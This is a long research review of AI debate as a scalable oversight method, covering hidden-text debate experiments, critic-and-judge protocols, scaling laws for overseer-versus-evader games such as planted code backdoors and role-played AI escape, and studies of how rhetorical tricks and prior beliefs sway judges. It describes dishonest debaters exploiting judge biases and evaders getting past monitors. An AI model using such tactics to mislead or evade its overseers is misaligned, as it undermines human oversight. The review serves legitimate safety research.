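*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY with a hidden text, presents the design in the opposite way, with the judge deciding on the quality of the arguments alone because it sees only the transcript. That would be true if the transcript contained no quotations. If it contains some, the judge can ignore the reasoning and compare the evidence, and the quotation-only debates suggest this would often be the better strategy.

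One reply is that it matters who retrieves the evidence. Michael and colleagues found that consultancies revealed more of the story than debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultancies, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage. A consultant with the wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the one line that matters, while an opponent in a debate has an incentive to find it. Having two sides therefore helps bring out the relevant evidence, but this doesn't show that the judge became better at following an argument.

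The other reply is that finding evidence is much of what an overseer needs. People supervising an AI system's report on a large scientific literature won't read every study. In the human debates, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing about 1,000 characters from a story of nearly 28,000. If debate did as well with thousands of documents, it would be useful even if it only helped overseers find evidence. Khan and colleagues leave open whether it would, since their stories were short and a scientific question may depend on far more evidence.

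This reply works only when a short extract can settle the dispute. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and they point out that a model may know things it can't cite. Even with the short stories they used, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the broader concern that an advanced system will have an advantage over people in reasoning and persuasion as well as in access to information.

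*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate may help most when it provides information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That would fit the QuALITY results, because Michael and colleagues' judges rarely had an opinion to revise. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

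A fairer test of the retrieval objection would add a neutral assistant, absent from all of these experiments, that finds the most relevant passages for both answers and argues for neither. If debate beat that assistant with the same number of quoted words, the opposing debaters would be contributing something that an ordinary search could not.

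## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but is less capable?

If the judge can read everything the debaters can, they have no hidden evidence to reveal, so debate helps only if the debaters reason better than the judge and the judge can learn from their reasoning. In experiments with this kind of capability gap, debate has helped some judges a good deal, made no clear difference to others and made a few worse.

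### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues went beyond the QuALITY stories and tested debate on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Those five covered school maths, formal logic, exam questions on many subjects, very hard science questions, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The ninth set used images, which the judge could also see.

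Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, each with an assigned answer. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks when the consultant was also assigned an answer. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline, and on the five sets where nothing was hidden from the judge, the result of that comparison depended on which model judged.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
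|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are not very informative because it had no stronger model to learn from. The results for the other two judges, of intermediate capability, suggest a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is uncertain, because if debate made no difference, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

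The images add little evidence because only one of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could process them, so it judged copies of itself. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Results with newer judges are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from about 85% to 79%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

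To find out why judges went wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge still missed it. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In half of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer, much as the human debaters had done with "displacement" in 2019.

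Changing the debate format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict either had no significant effect or lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak judge who writes out its reasoning follows it and ignores the debaters' better reasoning.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges did slightly better with consultancy when that answer was right, but much better with debate when it was wrong.

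Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the model answers 100 text questions with nothing hidden from the judge and gets 84 right, which is its actual rate. The figures for the judges are invented. After consultancy, a judge accepts 80 of the right answers and 13 of the 16 wrong ones, so 83 of its verdicts are correct. After debate, it accepts 72 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones, so 81 verdicts are correct. Debate looks slightly worse by overall accuracy, but it nearly halves the number of wrong answers that would be rewarded in training.

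On the questions with nothing hidden, overall accuracy was about equal under debate and consultancy for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. On the questions with a hidden article, consultancy was more accurate overall. Whether debate is preferable therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to withhold a reward from a right one.

The researchers reused sessions with assigned answers, so the model was never told it had a choice. The opponent in open debate also had to attack the answer even when it was plainly correct, which probably explains why judges rejected more correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, even if they choose the same answer.

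### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether better debaters lead to better verdicts. The five debaters were four models of different strength and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that wrote four arguments and submitted the most persuasive one. They debated one another in 512 pairings, with opening statements only. All five did better when they argued for the right answer.

Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on questions where the article was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together and the judge's accuracy barely changed. The results probably differ because a judge who can't see the article depends on the debaters to quote it, whereas one who can see the whole question can fall back on its own opinion. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to make the debater win more often without making the judge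 significantly more accurate. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign because selecting for persuasiveness is a rough substitute for training.

These debates were free-form, meaning debaters did not have to break arguments into the steps that the theoretical protocols require. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of debate without this structure.

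### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues obtained the largest gains without hidden evidence. Instead of assigning two answers to debaters, they had a proposer offer its own solution and let a critic agree or disagree with it. The critic declares its position, the two exchange arguments for two rounds, and the judge, who sees the whole problem, rules on the solution.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same solution. The researchers tried five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts under each method, and how often the critic's own opinion of the solution was wrong.

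| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% |

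For the first three pairs, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The two puzzle results are imprecise because there were few puzzles, with 95% intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The last two pairs showed no significant change, and their intervals rule out a gain of more than about 4 points.

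Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 49% of wrong solutions after consultancy and 22% after debate. The rate fell from about 70% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from about 61% to 33% for Qwen3.5-35B.

For Opus, though, part of this gain comes from consultancy's poor performance. Opus 4.5 was too strict when shown only the solution, rejecting correct solutions in 21% of all cases and accepting wrong ones in 16%. After a debate, it almost never rejected a correct solution, but wrong acceptances rose slightly, to 18.5%. A developer who now uses an AI judge without arguments would get more accurate rewards by switching to debate with this pair, but would not reward fewer wrong solutions.

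The team later added competition maths problems, which show even more clearly why the baseline matters. With the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. Hearing the proposer's defence lowered the judge's score, and the 6 points gained by adding a critic roughly made up for that loss.

On the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Omitting the rebuttals cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76 with Opus and from $0.49 to $0.13 with Gemini. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent critique is better value for judging finished answers, but leave open whether rebuttals help during training.

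### The critic has to know better than the judge

Debate helped three pairs and not the other two, and the programming results suggest that the difference doesn't depend simply on how much stronger the debater is than the judge. The smaller Qwen debater solved 65% of the problems and its judge 52%, a gap of 13 points, and debate didn't help. The larger Qwen debater and its judge were only about 9 points apart, but debate helped a lot.

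Elasky and colleagues found that a different gap predicts which pairs gain, namely how much better the critic is at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained, and no better or slightly worse in the other two. In the table of errors, for example, the gpt-oss critic misjudged 20% of the solutions, while its judge misjudged only 17% without help.

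Debate doesn't necessarily help when the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every debater was better at checking, including in the pairs where debate made no difference. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

The most convincing evidence for the condition comes from changing only the judge. The researchers took the programming debates by Qwen3.5-122B and had that same model judge them instead of the smaller one. They also tried simpler instructions for both judges. The scores are macro-F1.

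| Judge and instructions | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The debate scores barely change. Debate's advantage shrinks, as the condition predicts, because the judge gets better without debate and the critic has less to add.

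The table also shows that half of the original 14-point gain came from the instructions. They told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and write its own tests, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct programs. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. With gpt-oss, however, simpler instructions lowered the scores in every format, partly because the judge more often returned its verdict in an unreadable form.

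When the judge and the critic were the same model, the critic's opening still added about 5 points over showing the judge only the solution. A second look at a problem seems to help even when the critic knows no more than the judge, perhaps only because it adds computation.

### The judge has to check the critique

The second condition is that the judge does its own checking after reading the criticism. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, for example by tracing a program or building a counterexample. In the three pairs that gained, judges checked in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts they gave after a debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic in the transcript, these two judges tended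 to summarise what each side had said.

In one of the successful cases, a program for building tree diagrams was supposed to reject requests that no tree could satisfy, but the limit it used was too low. A judge who saw only the program reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted it. In the debate, the critic explained what the limit should be. The judge worked out the limit again for itself, made up a small test that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program returned a tree that didn't match the request.

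The gpt-oss judge had a similar chance and missed it. The program gave a wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so, although it misstated what that output would be. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not have, and then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics also invent flaws, and in the programming debates they objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of all cases, sometimes based on a faulty trace of the code. A judge that doesn't run the program can easily believe such a trace.

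The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairs of models. The judge swap supports the first condition. The second is more doubtful because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so it is unclear whether failing only one would remove the benefit. Those two pairs were also less capable overall. A single AI reviewer labeled who checked what, and no human verified its labels. Elasky and colleagues describe the first condition as a hypothesis that their results support, and they recommend that developers measure the gap between critic and judge on their own tasks before relying on debate.

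The choice of tasks also matters. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs with debate, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. The team blamed the benchmark, citing its own automated review, which found a problem with 57% of the tasks. In one, for example, the description includes both the first and last day of a period, but the test expects one day fewer. A correct program fails such a test, so a judge who rightly accepts it is scored as wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the team offered it after a bad result, and rerunning the debates on the repaired tasks would be a good way to check it.

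### A debate, or a better grader?

In an online discussion of the study, a researcher with experience of earlier debate experiments objected that this format isn't really adversarial. The critic works through the problem, decides whether the solution is right and reports its decision. The researcher sees the format as a scaffold for a grader and thinks it doesn't test what happens when a capable model tries to win.

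The team agreed that the format is collaborative. They had chosen it to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy, where nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. They also planned to train models both with a purely competitive reward and with a mixed one. Under the mixed reward, the two sides compete when they disagree and earn nothing when they agree, except that both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. This gives the critic a reason to object. But during training on tasks with no known answers, the weaker judge has to notice when both sides are wrong.

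The objection is right about what the experiment measures. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have dropped the judge, used the critic's opinion as the reward and got nearly the same result. The team said in the same discussion that the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic, even though their instructions told them to verify everything. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, since a judge can write out a careful-looking check and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

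A weaker judge is worth having only if the critic can't be trusted. To test that case, researchers would have to replace some critics with models that try to mislead the judge, then check whether the judge still does better with a critic than alone.

The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pair. Another commenter suggested that this might help the judge follow the argument, or might give both models the same blind spots. The team thought shared blind spots were more likely. If so, debate might show larger gains when the critic and judge come from different families.

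### Debate compared with other forms of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight breaks down as the gap between overseer and model grows. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which does the overseeing, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning is

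*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

where *E*_G is the Guard's rating at this game and *E*_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then relate these ratings to general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is good enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, then levels off once more ability no longer helps. The slope of the line is the number of game points a model gains for each general point. For example, suppose 100 more general points add 50 game points in both roles, and players with equal general ratings are evenly matched. A Guard rated 400 general points below its opponent is then 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

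They also consider a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so if each of two steps succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success |
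|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

Debate does best by a wide margin. The flat line for its Houdinis also looks encouraging, because it suggests that more capable debaters don't fool the judge more often. Engels and colleagues say they expected this from the adversarial format. A more capable model argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, so the two improvements can cancel out.

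The debates follow the 2024 design, with two possible answers to each question, so the 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The other games have different rules and different odds for a player who guesses, so the percentages are hard to compare. Better judges also win more debates partly because they know more answers to begin with. The main results use the questions about common misconceptions, where a strong judge may not need a debate, and the rating doesn't separate what the Guard learned from what it already knew. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles, ratings were mostly flat for both roles.

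Engels and colleagues also found that success rates in all four games fall further as the overseen model becomes stronger. Their calculation for debate assumes the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

### When does a second model add information?

A second model is useful when it can find a mistake that the judge would miss and the judge can confirm the mistake once it is pointed out. This fits the 2026 results and most of the 2024 results. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, copies of itself could add little, and Gemma 7B apparently couldn't use the arguments it was given. Any benefit appeared with judges between these two in capability, which needed help and could follow it.

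It also matters whether the second model chooses its side. If researchers assign each debater an answer, the judge learns nothing from which side a debater takes and must rely on the arguments. A critic that is free to agree also reveals its opinion, which the judge can copy without understanding the argument. This could explain a good part of the difference between the small gains of 2024 and the large ones of 2026, although the models and tasks changed too.

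When people oversee a system far more capable than they are, the first condition should be easy to meet, because the system will make plenty of mistakes that a capable critic can find and they can't. Confirming those mistakes will be harder. In the 2024 logic debates, the critic often pointed out the flaw correctly and the judge still ruled the wrong way. A better critic would not necessarily have changed that.

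## Can debate correct a judge who starts with a wrong belief or a bias?

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have believed it before the debate began. If 60% of judges start out right and nobody changes their mind, accuracy after the debate is 60% even though the debate had no effect. Some researchers therefore ask judges for their answers before the debate, then count how many move towards the right answer and how many move away from it.

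*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs among the sources of systematic human error, along with limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Systematic errors push verdicts in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over thousands of verdicts as random errors tend to. A model trained on those verdicts can therefore learn to exploit the errors.

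### Opposing views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles. In each session, a judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

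| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy (p < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues stress that its lead was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2). But debate raised both groups by 7 points. The leads differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. A test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

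Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges. Someone's general view of the pandemic is apparently a poor guide to whether they can assess a claim about cloth masks, so the study is a weaker test of correcting wrong beliefs than the split between sceptics and mainstream judges implies.

Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions with either method, so debate's whole advantage for these judges came from protecting right answers. Among all judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, 33% changed it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

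Consultancy corrects errors because about half of the consultants argue for the right answer. When a mainstream judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched 78% of the time, compared with about 43% of the time in debates. But when the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 60% of mainstream judges abandoned the right answer. Consultancy's higher correction rate therefore doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether the consultant is honest.

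Judges in both conditions were overconfident. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, and a judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

### Ten topics that few people know about

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose subjects less familiar to most people than COVID-19, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and lab-grown models of embryos. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten topics, each pair with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

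Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. This sorted them into "grounded" judges, who had the right general belief, and "erroneous" judges, who had the wrong one. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. They chose again after the debate or consultancy. In the debate about this pair, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge had no verified quotations and could not look anything up.

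The study includes 507 human decisions, and each person took part in only one session. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Condition | People | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
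| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

(These groups add up to 493, so the table covers slightly fewer people than the headline figure.)

The 16-point gain in the second row is the study's main result. It comes from 23 people who changed their answers, 19 of them to the right one. Because the whole group started below 50%, random switching would also have improved its accuracy, but it would have brought only 13 or 14 of the 23 to the right answer.

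Sixteen points is probably an overestimate. People in the third and fourth rows read the same kind of debate and answered before any discussion, and their gains were smaller. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is easier to believe and closer to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The consultancy group started 10 points above the main debate group, and the difference between their final scores (48.8% for consultancy and 57.6% for debate) could be due to chance with groups of this size. Consultancy had a clearer effect on confidence, which rose on average from 57 to 73 out of 100 even though accuracy did not improve. In the main debate group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

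Judges who started with the wrong general belief were more accurate after debate, but most still answered incorrectly. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 judges with the wrong belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain about 4 points more than the others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

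Judges' confidence after a debate was a fairly useful guide to their accuracy. Among people who judged the same point the debate had covered, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

The last row of the table tests whether beliefs gained from a debate carry over to related questions. If a debate about American policy convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, that person should also do better on a question such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People scored 58.4% on these related questions, with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The experiment therefore can't show whether beliefs carried over, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers because the score is almost the same as the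 57.6% in the main group.

### Did the models really do worse than people?

The researchers tested each AI model in two ways. In one, the model answered, read the debate and answered again. In the other, its instructions gave it a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the runs and false in the rest.

| Judge | No instructed belief | p | Instructed belief | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
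| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 0.044 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0.16 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 1.0 | 50.3% → 60.1% | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 1.0 | 53.8% → 60.9% | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 0.068 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 1.0 |

When they were not told to hold a particular belief, three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, were all less accurate with debate than alone. Only Gemma-3-4B's drop was significant, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance. This resembles the 2024 result for Gemma 7B, which also did worse with debate.

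The contrast between the larger models and people depends heavily on their starting accuracy. People began near 50%, so they had more errors to correct. The larger models began at 85% or more, probably because they had already learned the facts in training. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 points and the pooled human judges gained 10, but GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors, more than a third compared with about a fifth.

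Assigning beliefs to the models lowered their starting accuracy to the human level, and two of the five then gained 7 and 10 points, much as people did. But a model told to hold a false belief differs from a person who holds one. The judge had to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may conflict, so some results may reflect how a model handles its instructions. When told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 had improved without instructions, so it could evidently learn from these debates, and its fall may reflect role-play more than persuasion.

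Rahman and colleagues' GPT-4o judge scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as the human participants, so they found no sign of a general weakness in model judges. When they gave it personas that copied the participants' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs, it scored 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. They suggest that judges with personas could supervise advanced models. The personas made GPT-4o's verdicts more like the participants' after consultancies, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%, but not after debates, where it was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with them. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated. It is also unclear why describing a person's age, politics and opinions would make a model better at assessing claims about a virus.

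The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the title. Debate helped people on unfamiliar facts, harmed at least one very small model, and had varying effects on larger models. These experiments don't show that people judge arguments better than models do. After the debates, the larger models that had not been told to hold a particular belief were right 79% to 96% of the time, compared with about 59% for people. That lead comes mostly from the models' existing knowledge, which would not help them with questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

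### Judges who trust the model

A judge may also start with the belief that the model is right, as someone paid to check the work of a highly capable AI system probably will. The usual form of consultancy can't measure the effect of this expectation, because the consultant is wrong half the time and trusting it is no better than guessing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues designed the two studies in *Confirmation bias* to be closer to real use, telling participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

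The first study had 192 participants and used difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked freely with the model, and gave new probabilities. Half first had to read arguments that GPT-4 wrote for both answers, which is close to double consultancy. The researchers also tested whether paying for good answers helped.

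Reading both arguments did not improve participants' accuracy overall, but it did on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. These were only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 8 points on them would add just 2 points to the overall score. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy and similarly found that hearing the other side helped most when the model's own answer was wrong.

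In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the work by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a model had done better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. Part of the original success may have come from participants answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

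These studies don't test debate, because no two models argued with each other. They do suggest that debate experiments should include a condition in which the judge knows which answer the model would have given by itself. In most debate experiments the judge doesn't know this, but a real overseer often will, and may side with that answer before the debate starts.

### Tricks of presentation

A judge with no opinion about the question can still have biases that a debater could use. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four rhetorical tricks on 369 people. Each person read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (using early information to influence how the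 judge sees what comes later).

The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

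Two features of the design limit what the study shows about debate. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and had pushed none of them the other way, so the tricks were more persuasive than average. More importantly, they rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent could not object to a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. Debate is supposed to work because the opponent raises such objections, so the study measures how biased people are when nobody points out the trick.

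The same experiment produced a larger effect that the researchers had not set out to test. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could be due to the second pair being harder.

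Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, perhaps with a checklist. However, people who notice the physical evidence may just be better at solving detective stories.

### Would a jury help?

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses systematic judge errors in protocols that keep splitting the disputed claim. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, such errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a jury of different judges may reduce this risk. On this view, a judge's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the claims it gets wrong most often, if a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them.

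A jury helps when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. With seven judges, it is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time however many judges there are.

Carro and colleagues tested human juries by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers as votes. The participants never met. Majority verdicts rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases). Confidence-weighted voting was the most accurate method for human judges, though it beat a plain vote by two groups out of 72.

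The averages obscure a large difference between juries, because a vote can't remove an error that most members share. After the debate, 83.3% of majority verdicts were correct when most members had started with the right general belief, but only 41.7% were correct when most had started with the wrong one. Weighting votes by confidence raised the lower figure to only 44.4%.

Discussion did not help either. The 127 people who discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes scored 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The 105 who discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

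To control beliefs more closely, the researchers assembled panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy what to believe, so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Voting after the debate produced small gains that were not statistically significant. Requiring three judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

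The copies tended to give in to the majority. On three-judge panels that did not have to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When consensus was required, 53.8% of the minority judges changed. On the three-judge panels without a consensus rule, lone judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief moved to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The judges with the true belief gave way more often despite being more confident on average. However, the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for confidence (p = 0.22), and the copies may have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly than the instruction to hold a true one.

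Mixed panels, which combined models from different developers with different personas, did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of panels of identical copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. On the mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority changed their minds more often than judges in a correct one. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference for either kind of panel. These results fit the argument for diverse juries, but the mixed panels varied both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The researchers also did not test simple voting with mixed panels, although voting had worked best elsewhere.

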